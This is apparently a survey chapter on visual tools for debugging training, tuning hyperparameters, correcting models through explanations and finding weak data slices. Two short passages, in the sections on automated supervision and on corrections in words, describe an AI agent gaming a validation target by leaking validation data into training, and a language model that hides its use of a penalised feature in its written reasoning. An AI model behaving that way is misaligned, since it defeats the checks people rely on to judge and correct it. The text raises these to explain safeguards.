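CNNVis analyses one saved snapshot of a network. It groups similar neurons, bundles the connections between them, and lets the user colour the connections by weight or by how much the weight has recently changed. One expert used it on a run whose loss had stopped falling while accuracy was still poor. The weights were hardly changing, most of them were negative, and the number of neurons with zero activation increased towards the upper layers.

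The neurons used a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 1 through weights of −0.5 and −0.3, the sum is −1.3 and its output is 0. A small change in the weights leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and training cannot adjust the weights. The expert added batch normalization, which re-centres a neuron's sums across each batch. If four images give sums of −1.3, −0.9, −2.1 and −1.7, subtracting their average of −1.5 leaves 0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.2. The neuron then has a positive output for two of the images and can learn again.

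The expert had earlier given up on the problem after reading through a lot of printed debugging output. The repaired network reached an error of 9.43%, but this result does not strongly support the diagnosis. Batch normalization also helps many networks without dead neurons, so an engineer who added it on a hunch might have got the same result.

A snapshot also has to come from the right moment. Liu and colleagues pointed out that one snapshot is often not enough to explain why training went badly, and that it is hard to choose a few informative ones from thousands. Experts who tried early tools repeatedly asked for live displays. One expert consulted for *DeepTracker* (2018), which visualizes the training logs of image networks, wanted to stop a bad run as soon as the display showed a problem.

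*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) is meant to help designers decide how many layers a network needs and how many filters (pattern detectors) each layer should have. While the network trains, the tool samples patches of the input images and records how strongly each filter responds. For each layer, it shows a histogram of perplexity, which here measures how many filters share the response to a patch. In a layer of four filters, responses of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give a perplexity of 1, while responses of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 4. When the histogram stops changing, the layer has settled and is worth examining. A heatmap then shows filters that respond to nothing or to everything, and two maps show which patches a filter detects and which filters duplicate each other.

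In a network for recognising handwritten digits, half of the 20 filters in the first layer hardly responded to anything. Pezzotti and colleagues cut that layer to 10 filters and a later one from 500 to 100, and accuracy stayed at 98.2%. In a second network, which looks for dividing cells in images of tumours, one layer looked unnecessary in the display, and removing it left accuracy unchanged at 95.9%. The researchers who had built that network said they had reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications. This example is better evidence of the display's usefulness than the digit one, because it suggests the display could have saved them some reruns. Both changes made the network smaller and faster but didn't improve its accuracy.

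### A wrong explanation that survived for 300,000 iterations

Generative models are harder to train than classifiers, and their runs can fail when the loss becomes infinite or undefined. *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents DGMTracker, a tool for tracing such failures. It uses the whole history of a run and links the loss curve to the flow of activations or gradients through the layers and to the history of individual neurons. Thousands of lines on one chart would be unreadable, so it draws a sample chosen to keep the outliers. For a suspicious neuron, it also estimates how much other neurons contributed to its output.

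One expert was training a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into random variables and rebuilds the image from draws of those variables. Its loss became undefined at iteration 24,397, 13 iterations after a sudden jump. A log that recorded every hundredth iteration would probably have missed the jump. The expert clicked on the jump and traced the problem to a layer that sets the variance of the random draws, and from there to one picture with a bright green background.

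The expert replaced the picture and trained again. Earlier runs had failed between iterations 10,000 and 30,000, but this one continued to about 300,000 before failing in a similar way on a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If the expert had planned to stop at 100,000, the green picture would have looked like the only cause.

The underlying weakness was in the network's design. The layer produced a number y, and the network used e^y as the variance, which guarantees a positive value. But when y rises from 5 to 10, e^y rises from 148 to about 22,000, and the random draws become very large. The expert switched to ln(1 + e^y), which is also always positive but rises only from 5.01 to 10.00, and the failures stopped. The display led the expert to the right layer, but identifying the cause also took a failed repair and some mathematics.

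The same tool helped explain a known problem in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. Under one version of the loss, the generator minimises log(1 − D) for its own images. The discriminator computes a score and converts it into D, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that score has size D. The generator therefore gets a useful signal at D = 0.5 but almost none at D = 0.001. In the expert's run, the discriminator learned to spot the fakes within a few iterations, so the gradients vanished while the generator's images were still poor. A common alternative is to maximise log D, which gives a gradient of size 1 − D that is large when the images are bad.

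*Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training*, a 2025 paper, treats GAN training as a progression from fitting the data to collapse. It measures how badly the model blends distinct kinds of image by how sharply the generator's output changes when its random input changes slightly.

### Searching for better settings

Curves and activations can suggest which setting to change, but seldom what value to give it. Eisler and Meyer call this tuning "more an art than a technique". The simplest automatic approach, grid search, tries every combination. Five values for each of four hyperparameters make 625 combinations, which would take one machine 52 days at two hours each.

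Other methods train poor candidates for fewer epochs. Successive halving might train 16 combinations for one epoch, then continue the best eight to epoch 2, the best four to epoch 4, the best two to epoch 8 and the winner to epoch 16. That takes 48 epochs in total, while training all 16 to the end takes 256. It can discard a combination that starts slowly but would have finished first, such as one with a low learning rate. A person looking at the curves might notice that the one in ninth place is still falling steeply while the eight ranked above it have flattened.

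*VisEvol* (2020) gives the analyst a larger role in an evolutionary search, which creates new combinations of settings from successful ones. Suppose one good model has a learning rate of 0.1 and four layers, and another has 0.01 and eight layers. Crossover might produce a model with a learning rate of 0.1 and eight layers, and mutation might then change eight to nine. The analyst controls crossover and mutation through linked views, compares models by performance and by how much they differ, and picks several to vote on each prediction. Diversity is useful because three models that make the same mistakes are no better than one. The evidence for the tool is two use cases on real data and interviews with experts. One could test whether the analyst adds anything by letting the same algorithm run unattended for the same number of models.

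BEAMES, a tool covered in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, similarly generates many regression models with different algorithms and hyperparameters, and the user chooses among them by inspecting their errors. Choosing by inspection makes sense when a single score leaves something out. For example, a bank may prefer a model with a slightly higher average error if it makes fewer very large errors. An automatic search can take this into account only if somebody has written the preference into the score.

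People can also search over the architecture, which is the number, size and arrangement of the layers. In *A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning*, the user works from the first layer to the last, removing filters that add little or enlarging layers that have too few, and retrains the network after each change. A 20-layer network could therefore need 20 reruns, which would take nearly three weeks if each took a day.

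Small differences between runs may also be due to luck, since each run starts from random parameters. In the CNNVis comparison, the base network beat the one twice as wide by 0.14 percentage points, or 14 images in a test set of 10,000. Only repeated runs with different random starts can show whether such a gap is real, and they multiply the computation required again.

### Large models and automated supervision

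The tools named above, from CNNVis to VisEvol, date from 2016 to 2020 and are now mostly of historical interest. Their displays do not scale to today's language models. Pezzotti and colleagues could show a layer of 4,096 filters in a square 320 pixels wide. At the same scale, a heatmap of a hypothetical language model with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons would fill about 60 full-HD screens.

Storage grows in the same way. DGMTracker's example network had about 220,000 weights, yet saving every snapshot with its activations and gradients would have taken over 5 terabytes. Liu, Shi and colleagues reduced this to 6.25 gigabytes by saving up to 3,000 snapshots of the weights and recomputing the rest when needed. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, 3,000 snapshots of the weights would take 600 terabytes.

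Research has not closed this gap. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (2024) found that tools for use during training mostly examine classifiers one iteration at a time or track simple quantities such as loss and gradients. It argues for tracking how a generative model's more complex data changes during a run, so that developers can correct a bias before spending compute on the whole run. In their 2026 survey, Xing and colleagues still found less support for training and the stages before it than for evaluation.

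Teams that train large language models rely on a few summary curves, along with test scores and sample outputs from saved checkpoints. They usually choose settings by training small models, then use those runs to forecast the large model's loss. In an invented example, three small runs, each with ten times the computation of the last, end with losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. The loss falls by 10% each time, so the next run in the series should end near 2.92. Real forecasts use more elaborate curves. Engineers can draw the forecast on the chart and investigate if the large run drifts above it. If the loss spikes, they often return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the next few batches of data.

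Software now does most of the routine supervision. It saves checkpoints, restarts jobs after hardware failures, raises alarms, stops weak trial runs and limits the size of gradients. But these automatic repairs can hide a fault. The expert with the failing autoencoder had often used gradient limits to keep such models running. The limits worked only some of the time, slowed training greatly and left the unstable variance formula in place.

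AI agents that write and run code can also take over much of the tuning. An agent can read the logs, suggest a cause, edit the configuration, launch another run and compare the results, for many small runs at once. But it can also repeat the autoencoder expert's mistake of accepting the first explanation that makes the error go away, so its diagnoses need the same repeated runs and controls as a person's.

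People still decide what the model is for, how much to spend and which measure counts as success. They also have good reason to decide for themselves whether to stop or restart a very expensive run, because that depends on deadlines and budgets that aren't in the logs. An agent told only to lower the validation loss could do so by adding the validation records to the training data. Keeping a final test set out of the agent's reach guards against that.

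## Correcting a model through its explanations

A model can rely on the wrong evidence even when every training chart looks healthy. Suppose the bank's riskiest branch still uses an old application form, and the model learns to predict default from the form's version. The validation loss stays low because the validation records contain the same correlation. Relabelling won't help, because the labels are correct. A loan officer who sees "form version" at the top of a feature attribution will know that something is wrong, but needs a way to act on it. Several methods let the officer correct the reason given in the explanation, and the software then changes the model accordingly.

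### Changing the weight of a word

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which users correct a model through its explanations. The paper's prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. One panel shows which words led to the prediction for the selected message. Another lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. Users can drag a bar up or down, delete a word or add a new one. Arrows show how each change affected the predictions, and an undo button reverses the change.

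The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which is simple enough for the bars to show its actual workings. It scores folder c for a message by multiplying

Pr(c) × Πₙ Pr(wₙ|c)^fₙ

where Pr(c) is the share of training messages in that folder and fₙ is the number of times word n occurs in the message. The probability of each word is

Pr(wₙ|c) = (pₙ + Fₙ) / Σₓ (pₓ + Fₓ)

Fₙ counts the word's occurrences in the folder's training messages. The other number, pₙ, is usually 1 and prevents a word that never appears in them from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets the user change pₙ, which has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word.

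Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder. "Ice" occurs once in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, where a fan mentioned ice cream. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 in both, so it favours neither folder. If a user drags the hockey bar up until p is 9, the word's probability in the hockey folder rises to (9 + 1) / (18 + 40), or about 0.17, and it now favours hockey by a factor of 4.3. Those nine imaginary occurrences would matter less as the user labelled more messages, so EluciDebug rescales them to keep their proportion to the real ones.

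Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with five labelled messages per folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. One group could only label messages, and the other could also see the explanations and edit the words. The table gives accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of the topic's messages that the classifier finds.

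| Average per participant | Labelling only (37 people) | Explanations and word editing (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word from the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (maximum 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The people who edited words ended up with about 36, while the other group's classifier always used ten that the software had picked. Having more words probably doesn't explain the first group's better score, because in a separate test the classifier did no better with 50 automatically chosen words than with ten. Its members seem to have chosen better words than the software.

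When the researchers later rebuilt the classifiers with every available word (third row of the table), the plain-labelling group, which had four times as many labels, did better. Editing words therefore makes most sense when examples are scarce or slow to label. It can also distract people from labelling. Three people in the editing group labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

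The participants also didn't take in everything on the screen. The panel showed that the size of each folder affects the prediction, but the editing group averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it.

### When the answer is right and the reason is wrong

A neural network has no bar for each word that a user could drag. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, get around this by turning corrections into training data, which any model can learn from. Their algorithm is called CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because it uses the attribution method LIME. It extends active learning as follows:

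1. Train the model on the cases that already have labels.
2. Choose an unlabelled case, usually one about which the model is uncertain.
3. Predict its label, and use LIME to find the parts of the input that contributed most.
4. Show the person the case, the prediction and the explanation, and ask for corrections.
5. Add the case and any corrections to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

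In CAIPI, the person has nothing to correct if the prediction and the explanation are both right. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label but doesn't correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the input that should not have mattered. Ordinary active learning would treat this last case as a success and add it to the training data, where it would be another example of the shortcut working.

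The software then makes several copies of the case, changes the marked part in each, and keeps the label. If a loan officer marks "form version" on an application from someone who defaulted, the copies have other form versions but are still labeled as defaults. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples. The changes should not affect the model's output, unlike the change in a counterfactual explanation. A model that relies on the form version will get some of the copies wrong.

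Teso and Kersting tried this on 70,000 images of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images the shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing, and in the test images it was random. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test images right. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. Five did no better than three. These gains are close to a best case, because the corrections were made by a program that was given the exact location of each patch and covered every training image.

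Whether a correction works also depends on the model. In another test, two rules fitted the labels equally well: the four corner pixels had the same colour, or three pixels at the top all had different colours. Corrections that favoured one rule had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but worked much better on a similar classifier that tends to use few.

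### Putting the reason into the loss

Counterexamples enlarge the training set, which gets expensive with large images or many corrections. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the correction to the loss instead:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the **prediction error**. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k. The term is therefore the same −ln(p) as in the bank's training run, summed over the cases.

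For the **penalty on wrong reasons**, a person sets Aₙ_d to 1 if input d should not matter for case n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. Training normally uses gradients with respect to the parameters instead. The penalty is zero if the model ignores the marked inputs.

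**Regularization**, the last term, is the usual penalty on large parameters θᵢ. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the two penalties count.

Suppose software reduces each photograph of a leaf to two numbers: x₁ is 1 if the leaf has dark spots, and x₂ is 1 if the background is dark; otherwise each is 0. The training set has one diseased leaf, with spots and a dark background, and one healthy leaf with neither. The model computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 2 and converts it to a probability of disease, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). Any two weights that add up to 4 give the same predictions, 88% for the diseased leaf and 12% for the healthy one, so the training labels can't distinguish one such pair of weights from another.

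A botanist now marks the background as irrelevant. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty is (1 − 2p)w₂. If w₂ is 4, the derivative is about −3.05 for the diseased leaf and 3.05 for the healthy one, and the squares add up to 18.6. The table uses λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.01.

| Weight on spots (w₁) | Weight on background (w₂) | Loss without the penalty | Loss with the penalty | Estimate for a diseased leaf on a light background |
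|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.31 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 88% |

Without the penalty, the mixed model has the lowest loss of the three, because regularization favours two medium weights over one large one. Ordinary training would therefore produce a model that relies partly on the background, even though the spots are sufficient. With the penalty, the spots-only model has the lowest loss. Adding a counterexample would also shift training towards the spots. A copy of the diseased leaf on a light background, still labelled diseased, adds 2.13 to the loss of the background-only model and 0.13 to the loss of the spots-only model.

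Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with grey patches like those in the clothing images. The uncorrected network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, where the patches' shades were random. Penalising the network for relying on the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by validation accuracy, but if the validation images contain the same patches, a model that uses them as a shortcut still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If the penalty is much larger, the labels barely affect training and the model does no better than guessing.

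### Diseased leaves on a telltale background

The patches in these tests were artificial, but a similar shortcut turned up by accident in a study of sugar beet. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to recognise leaves infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola* (*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, 2020). They had 2,410 images of small leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel, and 1,906 showed infected leaves. One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see.

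The hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that it identified infected leaves mainly from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that difference would be useless for detecting infection in a field.

A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf in every image and retrained the networks with a version of Ross and colleagues' loss. Their version applies the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, which summarises larger regions of the image, rather than to single pixels. They also tested the hyperspectral networks on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform average. The figures are balanced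 accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average non-leaf colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

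The original test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so the fall from 99% to 95% is not evidence against the correction. The last two rows are more informative, although the edited images are only a substitute for photographs of new leaves on other backgrounds. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the uncorrected network's score depends heavily on the replacement colour.

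The correction failed for the colour network. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, and none made the network ignore the background completely. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mostly on light outside the visible range, which the colour images don't contain. A penalty can discourage a shortcut, but the data must also contain better evidence for the model to use.

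### Editing the curves of a readable model

Correction is more direct in a GAM because editing its curves changes the model itself. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets doctors and data scientists redraw the curves without writing code. A user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or remove its effect.

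The user can also require that the curve only rise or only fall. The tool then makes the smallest change that meets this condition. If four equally common neighbouring values have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, it averages the two in the wrong order and gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. A straight line from the first score to the last would change the middle two more, to 0.23 and 0.37. A physician on the team chose the smaller change when editing a model of sepsis risk in children, because the curve for breathing rate had a flat stretch that a straight line would have erased. That stretch is typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need sepsis treatment.

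The team also edited a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia, trained on records of 14,199 patients. Its curve for age dropped sharply after 100, so a patient of that age got about the same risk score as someone 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, and the drop could have been an accident of the data. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), the earlier paper on the tool, notes that two complex models trained on the same data had learned the same pattern. Those models were about as accurate as the GAM but had no curve on which a doctor could easily have seen the problem.

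The team raised the predicted risk for the oldest patients to match that of slightly younger ones. After an edit like this, the tool recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. Among all 5,000 patients, the edit caused two new errors, lowering accuracy by only 0.0004. But it affected only 28 patients, so the model was newly wrong about 7% of them. In both errors, the model now predicted death for someone who had survived.

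Another panel shows who those 28 people are. For each of the other features, it compares the selected patients with all patients and computes

d = √Σ_b (s_b − a_b)²

where s_b is the share of selected patients in category b and a_b is the share of all patients. If women made up 45% of all patients and 70% of the selected ones, d would be √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. The panel puts the features with the largest differences at the top. For this edit, gender came second among the categorical features, because more women than men live past 100. A user who sees that an edit falls mostly on women can then check the model's accuracy for women separately.

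Accuracy on old records can't show whether an edit is right. The pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because they had received faster and more intensive care. This pattern may describe the past accurately, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could deny those patients the care that had kept them alive. The team removed the effect of asthma from the model. That edit could well make the model less accurate on the old records but safer to use. To find out whether it is safer, the hospital would have to track patients' outcomes after it starts using the edited model.

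### People disagree about what to correct

Seven data scientists who already worked with GAMs tried the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The estimated chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8%, and then fell. One suggested task was to raise the score for people with very little debt.

Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, because people with hardly any debt may have no experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they wanted a curve that moved in a single direction and the other because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third left the curve alone and wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps. They disagreed partly about the facts and partly about what the model should be for, and the tool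 can't settle either question.

Lenders must also be able to explain refusals, which gives them another reason to edit a model. Two participants said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns because applicants would not understand the explanations. Such edits can make a model easier to defend to applicants without making it more accurate or fairer. All seven participants gave the tool the highest score for enjoyment, but this is weak evidence that their edits were good.

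People can recognise a wrong reason when they know the right one. Schramowski and colleagues had 106 people watch a simulated model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. The participants knew the correct rule, which was that both top corners had to be white. As the model's accuracy rose to 100%, participants who saw correct explanations or none grew more trusting that it had learned the rule. Trust did not increase significantly among those whose explanations highlighted the wrong pixels. A loan officer has no such rule to compare with the model's reasons, and may reject a useful but unfamiliar pattern.

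This is even harder early in training, because a model that has seen only a few labels can produce almost arbitrary explanations. Teso and Kersting suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds. That avoids some confusion but gives up the chance to correct bad reasons early.

### Shortcuts that come back

After one shortcut is removed, the model may learn another. If the bank penalises its model for using the form version, retraining may shift the weight to the branch code, which carries nearly the same information. Editing one curve of a GAM avoids this shift because the other curves don't change, but any of them may already contain part of the same effect.

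Ross and colleagues use this tendency deliberately when nobody knows the right reasons in advance. Their software trains a model, marks the inputs it is most sensitive to, and penalises the next model for relying on them. After several rounds, an expert can choose among models that reach similar accuracy in different ways. On the digits with grey patches, one round restored normal accuracy, but by the last round some explanations highlighted the patches again. Each penalty removes options, so an old shortcut may eventually be the easiest one left. A developer who corrects a model therefore needs to check the new explanations as well as the old fault.

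Heatmaps can also be too vague to correct. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a highlighted red sports car. The model may have responded to the car, the type of car or the colour, and marking those pixels as irrelevant would penalise all three. Some newer methods let people correct named concepts such as "red" instead, but the model first has to learn concepts that match what people mean by those words. If an explanation doesn't reflect how the model works, the person may end up correcting a fault that exists only in the explanation.

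Corrections take effort too. In Ross and colleagues' test with coloured pixels, switching the network from one rule to the other took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images. The botanist's single decision about backgrounds took much less effort because software could find the outline of each leaf and apply the decision to every image, but few shortcuts are as easy to locate.

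Most of the evidence on correcting neural networks this way comes from simulated annotators. In the CAIPI experiments, the simulated annotator made no mistakes and found every irrelevant part that the explanation highlighted. Teso and colleagues noted in 2022 that many evaluations still worked this way, and that corrections from real people are bound to contain errors. EluciDebug had real users, but its classifier was far simpler than a neural network. The experiments therefore show that good corrections can change a neural network, but not how often a busy expert would supply them.

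### Corrections in words

Users of a language model can correct its reasons in ordinary language, for example by telling it to ignore an applicant's postcode. This is even easier than dragging a bar in EluciDebug, but its effect is less certain. Dragging the bar changes a known number by a known amount, whereas an instruction may work for some applications and fail for others. To check, the bank can make altered copies of an application, as CAIPI does, changing only the postcode and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

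For a lasting correction, a developer can fine-tune the model on such copies, all with the same correct answer. Penalizing input gradients is less practical because it requires access to the model's parameters and someone to mark the irrelevant words in long documents where a word's relevance depends on its context.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can try to correct this text as an explanation. A penalty on the text depends on what the model writes, whereas Ross and colleagues' loss measures how strongly the output responds to the marked input. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions the postcode, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the postcode or by using it without mentioning it. The second change would leave the fault in place and make it harder to detect.

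The people who check such reasoning may also be easy to influence. In a 2025 study by Schroeder and colleagues, a language model's suggestions shifted the labels that annotators chose, even though the annotators kept paying attention. A fluent explanation could plausibly have a similar effect on someone checking it for faulty reasons. If checkers wrote down which facts should matter before reading the model's reasons, they would at least have something to compare those reasons with.

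## Before release: finding where a model fails

Before the bank starts using its corrected loan model, it tests the model on past loans that were not used in training. Suppose the model gets 920 of 1,000 loans right, or 92%. The 80 errors might be spread evenly across borrowers, or 20 of them might fall on the 50 seasonal workers in the test set. In the second case, the model is right about only 60% of seasonal workers, compared with 93.7% of everyone else. The overall score doesn't show this difference, and it would still be 89% if the model got all 50 seasonal workers wrong.

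A slice is a subset of the data whose examples share a property and are scored separately from the rest. Visual tools serve the stage before release better than they serve data preparation or training, and many help people find slices where a model does poorly or work out what is going wrong in them.

### Queries and automatic searches

If the loan records have an employment column, the bank can compute accuracy for each type of employment with a line of code. Text has no such columns, so researchers have often read a small sample of errors and sorted them by hand. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of all the model's errors. Their tool replaces hand sorting with queries, such as "the question is longer than 20 words", and applies them to every case, including those the model got right.

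One of their examples is BiDAF, a model that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. A question asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, and the model named the composer of the 1996 version. Four of the ten experts in the user study suspected that such distractors (other names, dates or numbers of the right type) were a general weakness. A query found 192 errors of this kind, 5.7% of the total, which seems to support them. The correct answers tell a different story:

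| Cases | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The answer is a name, date, number or similar | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains a distractor | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of the right type | 88% |

Accuracy hardly changes when a distractor is present, although a direct comparison would use paragraphs without one. The 88% is less impressive than it looks because the last filter removes only wrong answers, which was bound to raise the figure. The experts who had believed in the distractor problem rejected or revised the idea after running similar queries.

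Queries also show how vague hand-made categories can be. Wu and colleagues asked the ten experts to recreate "imprecise answer boundaries", a category from a published analysis. The experts were very confident they had matched it (4.8 out of 5 on average), but their groups contained anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One expert allowed answers to be up to two words off at each end, while another required a high overlap with the right answer.

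A query can only find a problem that somebody has thought of. *iSEA* (2022) raises this objection to Errudite and extracts error-prone groups of texts automatically. For tables, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which searches combinations of feature values such as "country = Germany and education = bachelor's". It prefers slices with few conditions and many cases, because people can understand them and fixing them makes a difference. To measure how bad a slice is, it computes an effect size:

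φ = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(σ²_slice + σ²_elsewhere)

σ² is the variance of the individual losses. If the average losses differ by 0.2 and both variances are 0.25, φ is 0.4, which is between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) by the usual rule of thumb. The user sets the minimum with a slider. For a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.44 for people with bachelor's degrees, 0.49 for those with master's degrees and 0.56 for those with doctorates.

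Improving a model on one slice of the data can make it worse on another. *SliceTeller* (Zhang, Piazentin Ono and colleagues, 2022) lists automatically discovered slices in a matrix with their size and accuracy. When the user picks slices to improve, the tool estimates how training with more emphasis on them would affect the other slices, so a team can see the likely trade-off before retraining the model.

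Software can also group cases by their explanations. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) clusters cases by their feature attributions, which would separate applicants the bank's model refuses mainly for debt from those it refuses mainly for a short credit history.

### Bad slices that arise by chance

An algorithm that searches thousands of slices will find some that look bad by chance. *FreaAI* (2021) describes a tool that reports a slice only if it has a minimum size and passes a significance test. The test calculates how often a random draw of the same size would contain at least as many errors. The bank's model makes 20 errors on the 50 loans to seasonal workers. Fifty loans drawn at random from the 1,000 would contain four errors on average and practically never 20, so the model has a real problem with seasonal workers. A slice of ten loans with four errors has the same 60% accuracy,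 but about one random draw in 180 is that bad. Checking 1,000 slices of ten would produce five or six false alarms on average.

The usual significance threshold makes this worse, because it allows a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. Chung and colleagues calculate that with only eight independent tests, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with a fixed allowance of false-alarm risk. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each significant result adds some back.

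A correction like this limits the number of false alarms but doesn't identify which findings are false. The bank can find out by searching half of its test loans for suspicious slices, then measuring those slices on the other half. It should expect most of them to have higher accuracy the second time, because the search picked slices whose accuracy was low partly by chance. Even then, the results for small slices are uncertain. With 50 fresh loans, a measured accuracy of 60% could easily be off by 14 percentage points.

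Fresh data won't help if its labels are wrong in the same way. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examined a widely used set of exam questions for language models and found errors in more than 57% of the virology questions it checked. In 30% of the virology questions checked, the answer marked as correct was wrong. A model that answered every question correctly could score about 70%, and a developer who saw only the score might look for more virology texts to train on.

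### Working out what a slice has in common

For photographs, slice-finding software forms groups, or slices, by visual similarity and error, and a person has to say what the photographs in each slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a model to recognise everyday objects and ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of five of them, including trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 photographs from each slice and described where they thought the model failed. Some of the "slices" were random samples of errors.

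The researchers then gathered photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
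| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. This is probably because the algorithms disproportionately select errors. If one of them collects 20 snowy trains that the model missed, "trains in snow" fits the slice perfectly, even if the model recognised 200 other snowy trains. The three people who saw a given slice all described the same group in only 25% of cases, and each described a different group in 30%.

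Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counter-evidence, such as the snowy trains that the model did recognise, because people otherwise tend to collect examples that confirm their first idea. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) partly does this for models that locate objects in images. It clusters the errors, then adds nearby correct detections before computing each cluster's error rates. It also includes the surroundings of each object. In one example, a car detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. Language models write a first description of each cluster, and users can test their own suspicions by typing them in.

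A written description of a slice may still miss why the model fails there. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that most slice explanations are not connected to how the model reached its outputs. Their method uses models that first predict named concepts and then base the output on them, so it can trace a slice to a concept the model used. Most models in use are not built this way.

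### Changing an input and watching the output

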